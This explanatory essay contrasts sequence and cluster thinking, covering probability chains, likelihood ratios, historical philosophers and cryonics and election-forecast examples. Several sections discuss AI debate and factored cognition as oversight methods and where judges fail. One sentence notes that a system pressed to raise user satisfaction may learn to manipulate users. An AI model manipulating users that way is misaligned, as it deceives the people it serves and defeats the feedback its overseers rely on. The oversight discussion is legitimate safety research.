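# Cluster thinking and sequence thinking: one chain of reasoning or many weak considerations, and what AI debate can judge

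## Background: two ways to answer a hard question, and why AI oversight raises the issue

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of reaching a conclusion when no single piece of evidence settles the matter. In sequence thinking, a person builds one explicit model, a chain of steps that must all be roughly right for the conclusion to follow. In cluster thinking, a person considers what several separate perspectives imply and weighs the answers against each other, giving little weight to very uncertain ones. Holden Karnofsky named the two styles in 2014 in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The post was about where to give money, but the distinction also bears on the AI safety problem of how people can check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do.

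Suppose a bakery supplies cafés in one city, and its owner is considering whether to start supplying a neighboring city. The owner might reason that the cafés there want better bread than they get now, the van can reach them before they open, they will pay enough to cover the cost of the drive, and the ovens have room for the extra loaves, so the expansion will be profitable.

Or the owner might weigh several pieces of evidence. Two cafés there have phoned to ask about deliveries, new cafés keep opening in that city, and the adviser at the bank likes the plan. But a similar bakery tried the same thing two years ago and gave up, and the owner's last expansion ran well over budget. On balance, the owner concludes that the answer is probably yes.

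Each item in the second answer is a consideration, meaning a piece of evidence or argument that bears on the question without settling it. The owner could drop any one of the five and still have the other four to weigh. The first answer, however, needs every one of its steps. For example, it fails if the van arrives at nine, because the cafés will already have bought their bread elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of steps and signs

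The probability that a whole chain of reasoning holds is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Orloff and Bloom's notes for an MIT statistics course, *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, illustrate this with playing cards. The chance that the first card from a deck is a spade is 13/52. If it is, the chance that the second is also a spade is 12/51, so the chance of two spades is 13/52 × 12/51, or about 6%. If the bakery's owner gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the owner should doubt the conclusion despite believing each step.

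People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described an experiment in which subjects could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row (returning the marble each time) from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, which succeed with probability 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the single draw. That choice barely lowers the chance of winning, but it fits a general pattern in studies of gambles and probability judgments. Their explanation is that people start from the probability of one step and adjust downward too little. They give a harmful example similar to the bakery's case, in which a firm developing a new product needs a whole series of events to go right and its planners are too optimistic.

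Signs combine differently, and they are easier to work with as odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 2/3 has odds of 2 to 1. The probability equals the odds divided by 1 plus the odds.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the sign is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 counts in favour, a ratio below 1 counts against, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the sign is worthless. The rule for using it is short:

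new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, apply the rule to Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disease, using illustrative figures. One person in 15,000 has the disease. About 70% of people with it have at least one of a few eye problems, compared with 7% of everyone else. Having at least one of these problems therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10, and raises a patient's odds of having the disease from 1:14,999 to roughly 1:1,500. Although the evidence is strong, the patient almost certainly does not have the disease, because the starting odds were so low.

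Suppose the bakery owner starts at even odds and the signs have these invented likelihood ratios: 3 for the phone calls, 2 for the new cafés, 2 for the adviser's approval, and 1/2 each for the other bakery's retreat and the old budget overrun. The product of the five ratios is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with favourable signs as positive numbers and unfavourable ones as negative, so the everyday talk of "weighing" considerations has a fairly literal meaning. Adding another sign to a cluster can move the total either way, whereas adding another necessary step to a chain can never make the chain more probable.

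Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the considerations are independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Orloff and Bloom assume independence when they add a second sign of Marfan syndrome, the ability to wrap a hand round the opposite wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail. That sign has a ratio of 9, so a patient with both signs gets 9 × 10 = 90, which brings the probability of disease to about 0.6%. If the two signs tended to occur together in healthy people, 90 would be too high. The notes on conditional probability give an everyday example, in which someone hears the same "fact" from several people, finds it more and more credible, and then learns that they all got it from one source. The bakery's owner could easily make this mistake. If the bank's adviser likes the plan only because the owner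 mentioned the phone calls, the adviser's approval adds no new evidence. Its ratio should be 1 instead of 2, and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Good signs of a true claim often appear together because the claim is true, so they need to be independent only once the truth of the claim is fixed. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with a drawer of five dice that have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Somebody picks one at random and rolls a 7. The chance of an 11 on the next roll rises from about 2.7% to 3.7%, because the 7 has ruled out the two smallest dice. Yet for any given die, the first roll has no effect on the second, so the rolls are independent in the sense that weighing requires.

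Nobody at the bakery knows that the phone calls have a ratio of 3. Outside medicine and a few other fields, people mostly weigh evidence by feel, and they disagree about whether they should do anything else. Orloff and Bloom quote David MacKay, who wrote a textbook on information theory and thought a jury's job was in general to multiply carefully evaluated likelihood ratios. MacKay added that British appeal judges had overturned a verdict because the jurors had learned to use Bayes' theorem, the source of the rule above, on DNA evidence.

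### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgment, with a person marking what the system did as good or bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes where this method stops working. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot do others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether the answer is right even after hearing it explained, because the flaw is too subtle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers could judge an economic policy by waiting a few years and looking at growth, but a system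 learns very slowly from feedback of that kind. They could instead use a quick measure like user satisfaction, but a system under enough pressure to raise that number may learn to manipulate users.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out a way to study it even though no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, start from systems that match and sometimes surpass human experts. Their example is an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many choices, most of them defensible, but some rules are unstated. For instance, it should not compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then write up the most surprising one as though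 it had planned to from the start. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss such a violation.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate as one answer in 2018, after working on it at OpenAI. Two equally able AI systems argue over an answer, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The judge may know far less than either debater. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Each debater has reason to expose the other's errors, and the proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, training systems to win debates would also train them to be honest, even on questions the judge could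 never have answered alone.

Factored cognition addresses the same problem by splitting a large question into small, mostly separate tasks and combining the results. The research organisation Ought named the idea, and its *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question, which is hopeless if the question concerns an unfamiliar branch of physics. But the person can hand out up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, and each copy also has fifteen minutes and 100 assistants of its own. How much could such an organisation work out if no member ever sees the big picture? Factored cognition is a central part of Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI system, and the system then learns to imitate what the whole team produced. The method is attractive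 for oversight because a supervisor can inspect small, explicit pieces of reasoning much more easily than a finished answer.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The closest example may be a method Li and colleagues mention for training mathematical systems, in which one model criticises a proof and a second model criticises the criticism. Mathematics probably suits this method because a proof is a chain of reasoning that a single false step can invalidate.

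### What one checkable step can settle

Other proposals also split up the question. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, finds that most schemes for scalable oversight rely, explicitly or implicitly, on breaking a difficult task into parts that are easier to evaluate. Debate goes further, because the judge looks at only one of the parts. OpenAI describes the debaters narrowing their dispute until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. In the 2018 paper's main example, two systems argue over where somebody should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater follows a single line of argument and loses if it switches to another, so they never discuss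 Bali's nicer beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer.

This procedure seems right for the first version of the bakery question. If an opponent of the plan says that the van cannot arrive before the cafés open, the dispute narrows to when the van leaves and how long it takes to drive a stretch of road. A judge with a map can settle that. If the opponent is right, the plan fails even if the ovens have plenty of room.

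This goes wrong with the five signs. Say the opponent proves that the bank adviser who approved the plan was only repeating what the owner had said, and the judge confirms it. The odds that the venture will pay have dropped from 3:1 to 1.5:1, but it is still more likely to pay than not. A judge who sides with whoever was right on the one point examined will reject the plan, even though every statement the judge verified was true.

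The plan's defender can answer that the other four signs still stand. To check whether their combined weight is enough, the judge has to look at each sign and decide how much it should count. A judge can do this for four signs, but much of what a capable system knows may rest on thousands of cases, none of them important on its own. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between human players at OpenAI, made this point in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Barnes thought debate works badly or very inefficiently for knowledge that does not take the form of explicit steps, such as a rule of thumb that held up across all of a system's training data. The judge has no obvious way to check such a rule without going back through the data.

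Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty for amplification, conceding that splitting an interesting problem and solving the pieces separately "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". They reply that the splitting only serves to produce training examples, and that the trained system can still treat the problem as a whole. This helps with the system's speed and skill but does less for oversight, because the examples still come from people combining separate answers. If that process handles scattered evidence badly, the system learns to handle it badly too.

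The answers to some questions depend on the total weight of many considerations, and the theory of debate has begun to address such cases. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the correct papers in a field support it, so one bad paper usually changes nothing. In that example everyone agrees beforehand that each paper gets one vote, but there is no such agreement about how to weigh the signs in the bakery case. Two debaters could accept all five signs on the owner's list and still give opposite answers, because one of them thinks the other bakery's failure should count for much more. The argument may then contain no false statement for the judge to find.

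## What separates cluster thinking from sequence thinking

Two people can agree on every fact about a pair of charities and still give to different ones. In an example from Karnofsky's GiveWell post, one charity vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and the other does basic research meant to improve the odds that people will one day settle in space.

A donor who uses sequence thinking estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For a vaccine charity, the donor divides the drop in a child's risk of death by the cost of vaccinating the child. The donor then halves the result because the charity may understate its costs and overstate its evidence, and halves it again because the staff may be less competent than they seem, leaving a quarter of the original estimate.

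For the space charity, the donor guesses how much a year of research raises the chance of colonization, multiplies that by the value of colonization (measured in lives saved), and divides by the annual budget. The donor then discounts the result by 95% because the numbers are so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and 95% because charities of that type have a better track record. This leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1/8,000, of the original figure.

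The vaccine charity's estimate is also cut, to a quarter of its original value, so the discounts favour that charity by a factor of 2,000. Even that can be outweighed, because the number of people who might someday live in space is enormous. If the raw estimates put the space charity a million times ahead, it still leads by a factor of 500 after the discounts. In Karnofsky's version, the space charity does come out ahead and gets the money.

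A cluster thinker starts from the same estimates and doubts. The vaccine calculation gives a good result and is unlikely to be badly wrong, which is a major point for that charity. The space calculation also gives a good result, but it is too uncertain to count for much. The space charity's lead after all the discounts is another point in its favour. However, the vaccine charity seems to be the better organisation, experts favour it, and similar charities have done well. The donor is fairly confident of all three points, so they give the money to the vaccine charity.

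Both donors considered expert opinion. The sequence thinker treated it as an 80% discount, which is too small to overturn a millionfold lead. The cluster thinker counted it as a separate reason to choose the vaccines, so its weight couldn't be reduced by any number in the space calculation.

Karnofsky gives the form of sequence thinking as "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". In cluster thinking, one perspective implies X, another implies not-X, a third implies X, and the thinker weighs them and settles on X. A perspective can be a crude comparison, such as "plans like this have gone badly before", or a complicated model. The cluster thinker combines the perspectives' conclusions without trying to fit all the information into one perspective.

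### Limits on weight, robustness and normality

A cluster thinker limits how much an uncertain perspective can count, however dramatic its implications. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. A sequence thinker can account for uncertainty by lowering an argument's probability, but still multiplies that probability by the stakes, so large enough stakes can determine the decision even when the probability is one in a million.

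The limit on an argument's weight depends on how certain the argument is. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried in the comments that cluster thinking might lead a donor to prefer a transparent opera charity with excellent staff and plenty of room for more funding to a vaccination charity that was only average in those respects. Karnofsky replied that extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, but highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly if the stakes are overwhelming. A donor who knows that the vaccines save lives can therefore let that fact outweigh the opera charity's advantages.

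Karnofsky calls this kind of certainty robustness. He defines it loosely, as something like the odds that a person's view would stay the same if they had more information, perspectives or intelligence, or that a model's conclusion would stay roughly the same if someone improved the model. A 50% chance that a coin lands heads is robust, because another week of examining the coin probably wouldn't change the estimate. A 50% chance that a charity fails for some reason nobody has thought of is much less robust, because a week of phone calls could move it to 10% or 90%. A single calculation treats both estimates the same way by default.

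One half of the definition can hold without the other. A donor might still prefer the vaccines after any amount of new information, even though one of the models behind that preference would fail after a single correction, because the other models support the same choice. Karnofsky admits that the term needs a more precise definition.

Because robustness matters so much, a cluster thinker can find no fault in an argument and still mostly ignore it. Karnofsky advises anyone trying to persuade such a person to reduce the uncertainty, since showing that the argument has no visible flaws is not enough. For instance, Karnofsky took the case for giving to people in poor countries more seriously after learning that respected people mostly agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox.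 None of these facts was needed to answer a particular objection. A cluster thinker's distrust is hard to use in AI debate, where a debater attacks an argument by exposing a flaw in it, because the judge has nothing to check if the debater distrusts the argument but can't find the mistake.

Regression to normality is the habit of demanding more robustness from an argument as its practical implications get stranger. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine being drunk and having what seems like an excellent reason to jump from a height. The drunk person could lower their estimate of the benefits to correct for being drunk, but they would be using the same impaired judgment to decide how much to lower it. It is safer to have a fixed rule that strange and dangerous actions need very solid reasons.

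A cluster thinker can include this rule as one more perspective, according to which conventional wisdom is right and what seems normal is good. Karnofsky calls the rule's connection with cluster thinking loose, and a person could use either without the other. For example, someone might weigh five eccentric theories against each other and give conventional opinion no weight. How much deference makes sense depends on what the person knows. Amateur investors should assume that their stock picks are worthless, however good their reasons seem, while someone with expertise has less reason to. Karnofsky thinks that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, defer too little to what is normal, and that most other people defer far too much. He also acknowledges that deference can encourage people to conform to terrible beliefs.

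### Distinctions that look similar

Both donors used the same calculations, and the sequence thinker's answer depended largely on a gut feeling about the value of colonizing space, so the difference between the two styles is not that one calculates and the other relies on intuition. Real examples can also be hard to classify. Karnofsky treats the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares ways of spending money on the world's problems, as close to pure sequence thinking because its published reasoning centres on benefit-cost ratios. Ben Todd objected in the comments that a panel of economists makes the final ranking and often departs from the order of the ratios, which looks like cluster thinking. Karnofsky answered that the panel does not seem to disclose its reasons for the changes, and conceded that few if any examples are completely pure.

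Both styles can use inside and outside views, though people often mistakenly equate sequence thinking with the inside view and cluster thinking with the outside view. Taking the inside view means laying out how a particular plan would cause its results, while taking the outside view means looking at experts' opinions or at how similar plans turned out. Cluster thinkers tend to give outside views more weight, but the sequence thinker in the charity example also used them, as discounts. A single outside view can even be someone's only model, as when an investor reasons that a restaurant will fail because most do. In Karnofsky's example of a cluster of outside views, a baseball team will probably win because it and its starting pitcher have winning records, its opponent has a losing one, and the game is at home.

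The contrast also differs from the one between deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and induction, where they do not. The donor's estimate of lives saved by space research was one long chain, but almost every number in it was a guess. An inductive argument can also have only one strand. *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), by the American philosopher Charles Peirce, describes a man with cholera who is cold and has no detectable pulse. A physician bleeds him, the man is well enough to be up and about the next morning, and an observer concludes that bleeding tends to cure cholera. Peirce thought this a fair inference if the observer knows nothing else, but one that loses all its force if the physician had tried the treatment a hundred other times without reporting the results.

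The distinction between one strong argument and many weak ones is closer to the distinction between sequence and cluster thinking. Jonah Sinick, another former GiveWell employee, proposed it in 2013, using the question of whether a quantitative degree raises earnings, and Karnofsky acknowledges the overlap. But an argument's strength is different from its structure. If a map shows that the only bridge to the neighboring city has collapsed, the bakery owner has a strong argument against the expansion with very few steps. The space calculation is a weak argument with many steps. A cluster can also contain strong arguments, even one strong enough to decide the matter alone.

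### Many considerations inside one model

The bakery owner's five signs are harder to classify. The owner multiplied their likelihood ratios and got odds of 3 to 1 that the expansion would pay. This is sequence thinking by one part of Karnofsky's definition, because it uses a single explicit formula. But the conclusion did not depend on any particular sign, so the reasoning does not have the form "A, and B, and C". The definition combines using a single model with relying on a series of steps that must all hold, and a person can do the first without the second.

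In an online argument about AI policy, one participant said they kept meeting people who thought a certain policy win would be worthless without some other, harder achievement. The participant thought the win could matter even without the harder achievement, and could describe how. They called this a disagreement between cluster thinking and sequence thinking. A critic replied that a sequence thinker could add the extra route to their model. A defender of the label answered that sequence thinkers tend to draw causal diagrams with too few arrows, and so mistake helpful things for necessary ones. The critic called this "definitional drift", arguing that overlooking a route has nothing to do with whether someone uses one model or several.

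The critic was right that a single model can include two routes to an outcome without making either one necessary. Suppose the harder achievement has a 10% chance of happening and would make the policy win worthwhile, and an independent route has a 20% chance of making it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. But the defender could fairly reply that a chain of steps joined only by "and" has no place for a second route. EA Forum's reference entry *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* repeats both parts of Karnofsky's definition, so either side could have quoted it. The exchange offered no data on whether people who like explicit models leave out more routes.

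A single model can even limit the weight of a dubious sign. Suppose the bakery owner dreams of cafés full of happy customers and assigns the dream a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which would raise the odds from 3:1 to 30,000:1. If the owner would have had a 10% chance of such a dream even with a bad plan, the ratio cannot exceed 10, because the probability of the dream given a good plan is at most 1, and this is divided by 0.1. Karnofsky regards both styles as approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs. Alongside the post, he published a formal framework in which highly uncertain models also have limited influence.

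Even if one model can do all this, the two styles still differ, mainly in how much knowledge they require. To put everything into one model, the owner has to work out how the signs relate to each other and how easily each could mislead. A cluster thinker needs only a rough idea of which conclusion each perspective supports and how far to trust it.

With this shortcut, the answer can depend on how somebody counts perspectives, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments. Suppose one method gives an estimate of 100 and another gives 1. Someone who combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, gets 10. If they then add a slight variation on the first method, which also gives 100, the mean rises to about 21.5, although they have learned little. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution is to keep track of how independent the methods are. But doing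 this properly requires a model of how all the methods are related, which is a step back towards using a single model.

The two styles also lead to the same conclusion when a calculation is so robust that it would outweigh all other considerations, as in some science and engineering. They differ most when a person has several rough views of a question and no good theory of how those views fit together. Many questions about where to give money are like this, and so is the bakery owner's.

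### Ropes, cables and chair legs

Karnofsky does not claim the distinction is original. He lists earlier work that overlaps with it, including Philip Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs and *Beware Brittle Arguments*, a post by Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the proposal for AI debate. Philosophers had been drawing similar contrasts for much longer.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), compared probable evidence to a rope made of many slender filaments. The rope easily bears a load that no single filament could. His example is the evidence that Charles I and Oliver Cromwell existed, which is so plentiful that asking for more would be absurd. By contrast, one demonstration, such as a proof in geometry, is as good as a thousand, and a single false step destroys it. Reid thus matched the style of reasoning to the subject, with chains for mathematics and ropes for questions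 about what has happened or will happen. He also thought that many weak pieces of evidence could add up to certainty. He was as certain that Rome existed as of any theorem in Euclid, and thought the agreement of many witnesses could equal a demonstration if they had no chance to coordinate their stories.

Reid also wrote that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence than the weakest link. This is true, but the comparison makes long arguments look stronger than they are. A physical chain with one weak link and many strong ones is about as strong as the weak link, whereas doubts about the steps of an argument accumulate, as they did in the bakery owner's four-step plan.

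In 1840 William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, described cases in which a theory draws support from classes of facts that are "altogether different", and named this the consilience of inductions. His example was Newton's theory of gravitation. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* quotes the passage, along with Whewell's claim that he knew of no theory with such support that had later turned out to be false. Consilience adds a requirement of variety to Reid's picture, since a hundred more observations of the same kind would not count. Coko, in *Hypothesis and Consilience*, contrasts Whewell with John Stuart Mill, who denied that explaining different classes of facts was an argument for a theory's truth.

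Consilience is stricter than cluster thinking because one contrary fact can be enough to set an idea aside. Whewell describes with approval how Newton tested the idea that gravity holds the moon in its orbit. If the idea was right, the moon should fall sixteen feet in a certain time. Newton's first calculation gave thirteen, so he put the idea aside. A cluster thinker might have kept it and counted the mismatch as one point against it. *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (2022) finds that Whewell's notion of consilience differs considerably from what later writers mean by the word.

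Peirce applied the rope image to philosophical method. Descartes had tried to rebuild philosophy on a "single thread of inference", and Peirce thought philosophers should instead copy the successful sciences and trust "the multitude and variety" of their arguments. He wanted philosophers' reasoning to form a cable, whose fibres may be very slender if they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected". He also wanted philosophers to doubt their own theories when careful and candid colleagues rejected them, which is close to Karnofsky's use of expert opinion as a separate perspective.

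A cipher that Peirce discusses later in the paper suggests how considerations can be both "intimately connected" and independent. One symbol makes up about 11% of the text, so it may stand for E. Another makes up about 8½%, so it may be T. Each guess is uncertain, but the letters have to form English words together, so every word that makes sense supports several guesses at once. The guesses are connected through the text, rather than by repeating one person's mistake. Haack (2020), in *From the Chain to the Cable*, finds the same pattern in Peirce's remarks on the translation of cuneiform, which began as speculation and ended up supported by many interlocking arguments.

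Two years after Peirce's paper, the English theologian John Henry Newman asked why people in Great Britain were so sure that they lived on an island (*Informal Inference*, in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, 1870). Few had sailed round it, but they had seen the maps, nobody had ever questioned those maps, and the country's history and trade implied that it was an island. Newman acknowledged that everyone might believe this on everyone else's word, but he still thought the certainty reasonable.

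According to Newman, people reach such conclusions by accumulating independent probabilities that are too fine to be useful separately and too numerous to turn into formal arguments. The mind performs an "unwritten summing-up", like adding the plus and minus terms of a series in algebra. Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is a written version of this sum. Newman also quotes Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who said that probable proofs "not only increase the evidence, but multiply it", as independent likelihood ratios do. He uses the word "cluster" for the separate reasons to believe that the earth rotates.

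Newman adds that this process is private. He argues that people recognise the force of a body of evidence as they recognise a face, without being able to list the features they relied on, and that what counts as proof for one person may not for another. If he is right, a reasoner may have excellent grounds for a conclusion and still be unable to lay them out for a judge.

Two twentieth-century philosophers applied the idea to disputes instead of certainty. In the essay *Gods* (1944), the British philosopher John Wisdom compared reasons to the legs of a chair instead of the links of a chain. He was thinking of legal cases in which both sides accept all the facts but disagree about, say, whether somebody took reasonable care. More investigation would not settle such a case, because the court has to decide what the known facts amount to. Two debaters who accept all five of the bakery's signs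 but disagree about the expansion are in the same position.

In *Challenge and Response* (1971), the American philosopher Carl Wellman called this kind of reasoning conductive argument. It supports a conclusion about a particular case with reasons about that same case. The reasons are not meant to prove the conclusion, and some may count against it. In one of Wellman's examples, a parent ought to take a son to the cinema, even though the lawn needs cutting, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone by tomorrow. Wellman's account fits everyday weighing better than the older images of ropes and cables, which have no fibres that pull the wrong way.

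None of these images includes a limit on how much one uncertain consideration can count. In the rope image, a thicker filament makes a stronger rope. Karnofsky needed a limit because some arguments about charity involve enormous numbers, which hardly ever happens with a question like whether Cromwell existed.

### Better decisions and true answers

Reid and Newman wanted to know what people may reasonably believe. Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguishes from correct beliefs. The cluster thinker who gave to the vaccine charity never settled how likely space colonization is or how good it would be. Many different answers would have been compatible with the same donation.

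This matters for AI debate and factored cognition because their users usually want a true answer to a question. A cluster thinker can say which charity to fund, but the donor's reasoning doesn't show how much the research raises the odds of colonization. The limit on uncertain arguments doesn't help answer that question, because it was meant to stop a bad estimate from controlling the donation.

Regression to normality could do harm here. It makes sense for a drunk person on a ledge, because doing nothing is safe and a mistake would be fatal. An AI system that did the same with factual questions would bias its answers towards what people already believe, so its supervisors would learn least from it on the questions where it knew something they did not.

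Belief and decision are not completely separate. Predicting the winner of a baseball game means forming a belief, and Karnofsky cites the success of forecasters who combine several models. So weighing perspectives may well produce accurate beliefs too, but the arguments about caution and strange actions do not show that it does.

Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that confusion also arises because people often don't say whether a number holds only within a model or is what they believe all things considered. With the figures above, the sequence thinker's model makes the space charity 500 times as good as the vaccine charity. A donor can report that result correctly without believing, on reflection, that the space charity is that much better. A debate judge who checked every multiplication would find no error, but would still need to ask whether the debater was only reporting the model's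 result or claiming that the space charity really is 500 times as good.

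## How reliability is gained and lost in chains and clusters

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people when they die, in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Break Cryonics Down*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates the chance that this will have worked by 2090 for someone who dies soon and gets a freezing of the usual quality. Ten things have to go right:

1. Civilization survives and its technology keeps improving.
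2. The cryonics organisation, or a successor, keeps the patient frozen the whole time.
3. Somebody is willing and allowed to pay a modest sum for the revival.
4. Brain science has working models of the relevant types of brain cell.
5. The freezing preserved the details those models need.
6. Cheap scanners can slice the brain and image it finely enough.
7. Software can restore most of the connections broken by slices and fractures.
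8. Cheap computers can simulate the whole scanned brain in real time.
9. The simulated person finds life worth living.
10. The original person has as much reason to identify with the simulation as with their own child.

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps going well. Hanson gives the fourth step 50% and the other nine 80% each, so the probability that all ten go well is 0.8⁹ × 0.5, or between 6% and 7%. Karnofsky, who calls this an excellent example of sequence thinking, describes the ten probabilities as 50 to 80% each. Ten steps at 50% would give a total of 0.1%, and ten at 80% would give 11%. Being slightly more pessimistic about every step makes a large difference, since ten steps at 70% give 2.8%.

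A single bad estimate can do far more damage. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky supposes that one step's probability should have been one in 100,000. If it was one of Hanson's 80% steps, the total falls below one in a million, however accurate the other nine are. Leaving out an unlikely step has the same effect, because a chain that omits a step treats it as certain. A single underestimate matters much less. If one of the 80% steps is in fact certain, the total rises by only a quarter. Karnofsky concludes that missing steps and overestimated probabilities will generally make plans look more likely to work than they are.

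People who accept the same list of steps can reach very different estimates. Jeff Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) collected odds of success from 1:4 to 1:435. Sometimes a single step accounts for the whole disagreement. A 2010 discussion on the economics site Econlib contrasted a 5% chance of simulating Hanson with a one-in-a-million chance of reviving his biological body. Someone who thinks a simulation is not survival can accept Hanson's first nine steps and still give cryonics almost no chance of success.

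Hanson thinks the purpose of the exercise is to expose such disagreements. The economist Tyler Cowen had told him that cryonics seemed extremely unlikely to work, without saying which part of the argument was weak. Hanson compares this to insisting that flying to Times Square is faster than driving while refusing to estimate how long any part of the trip takes. Cowen had replied that Hanson's judgment was just as holistic.

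One reader's response lends Cowen some support. The reader assigned probabilities to the ten steps, including 0.1% for the fourth, and reported a total of around one in a billion, which "seems about right to me". Hanson had used the same words about a total of 6%. The reader's figures actually multiply to about one in seven million. An answer that was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred still seemed about right, so the reader may have trusted an overall impression more than the multiplication. The chain was still useful because it showed that the reader and Hanson mostly disagreed about brain science and scanning, and hardly at all about the survival of civilization, so they could now ask a neuroscientist. A chain becomes more reliable when people investigate the doubtful steps it identifies.

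### Chains that make an event look too unlikely

Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will succeed. People who write down a probability for every step and multiply can underestimate it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied about 75%.

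Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities until the outcome looks almost impossible. Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is judging the later stages without considering what success in the earlier ones would show.

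Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage while a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, as in Silver's list. Multiplying six of those 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the actual chance of passing all six stages is about 27%, because half of candidates are strong and a strong candidate passes them all 53% of the time. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and has an 81% chance of passing the last two.

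Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found another sign that the 2% was wrong. Seventeen candidates were running, and each faced a similar series of obstacles. If the same reasoning gave each of them a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, but it should be 100% because one of them had to win. They argue that the dependence between stages can dominate the result, so even a rough estimate has to include it.

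Knowing about this problem doesn't make it easy to avoid. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. But people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens. Being wrong about several things in a row is especially hard to imagine, because it would suggest that one's whole understanding of the subject was wrong without showing what to replace it with. If a rival has been right about the first four stages, their opinion of the fifth deserves more trust, even from someone who can't see how they reached it.

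A chain also gives too low an estimate if it treats an avoidable step as necessary. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so Silver's sixth stage never mattered. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on pessimistic predictions, criticises people for the same mistake when they consider only one way a technology could succeed. Hanson's second step may be avoidable too. In *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson suggests fixing the brain's proteins in place with chemical bonds, so that patients could be stored near room temperature and wouldn't depend on an organisation that might fail. He also notes that 2090 is only one possible date, and that the full chance of revival is something like a sum over all future times.

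Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people prefer moderate probabilities. If someone splits an 80% step into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. Someone who gives each part 80% cuts the step to 64% without learning anything. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by listing more steps. People who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they hesitate to give 95% even when it is correct.

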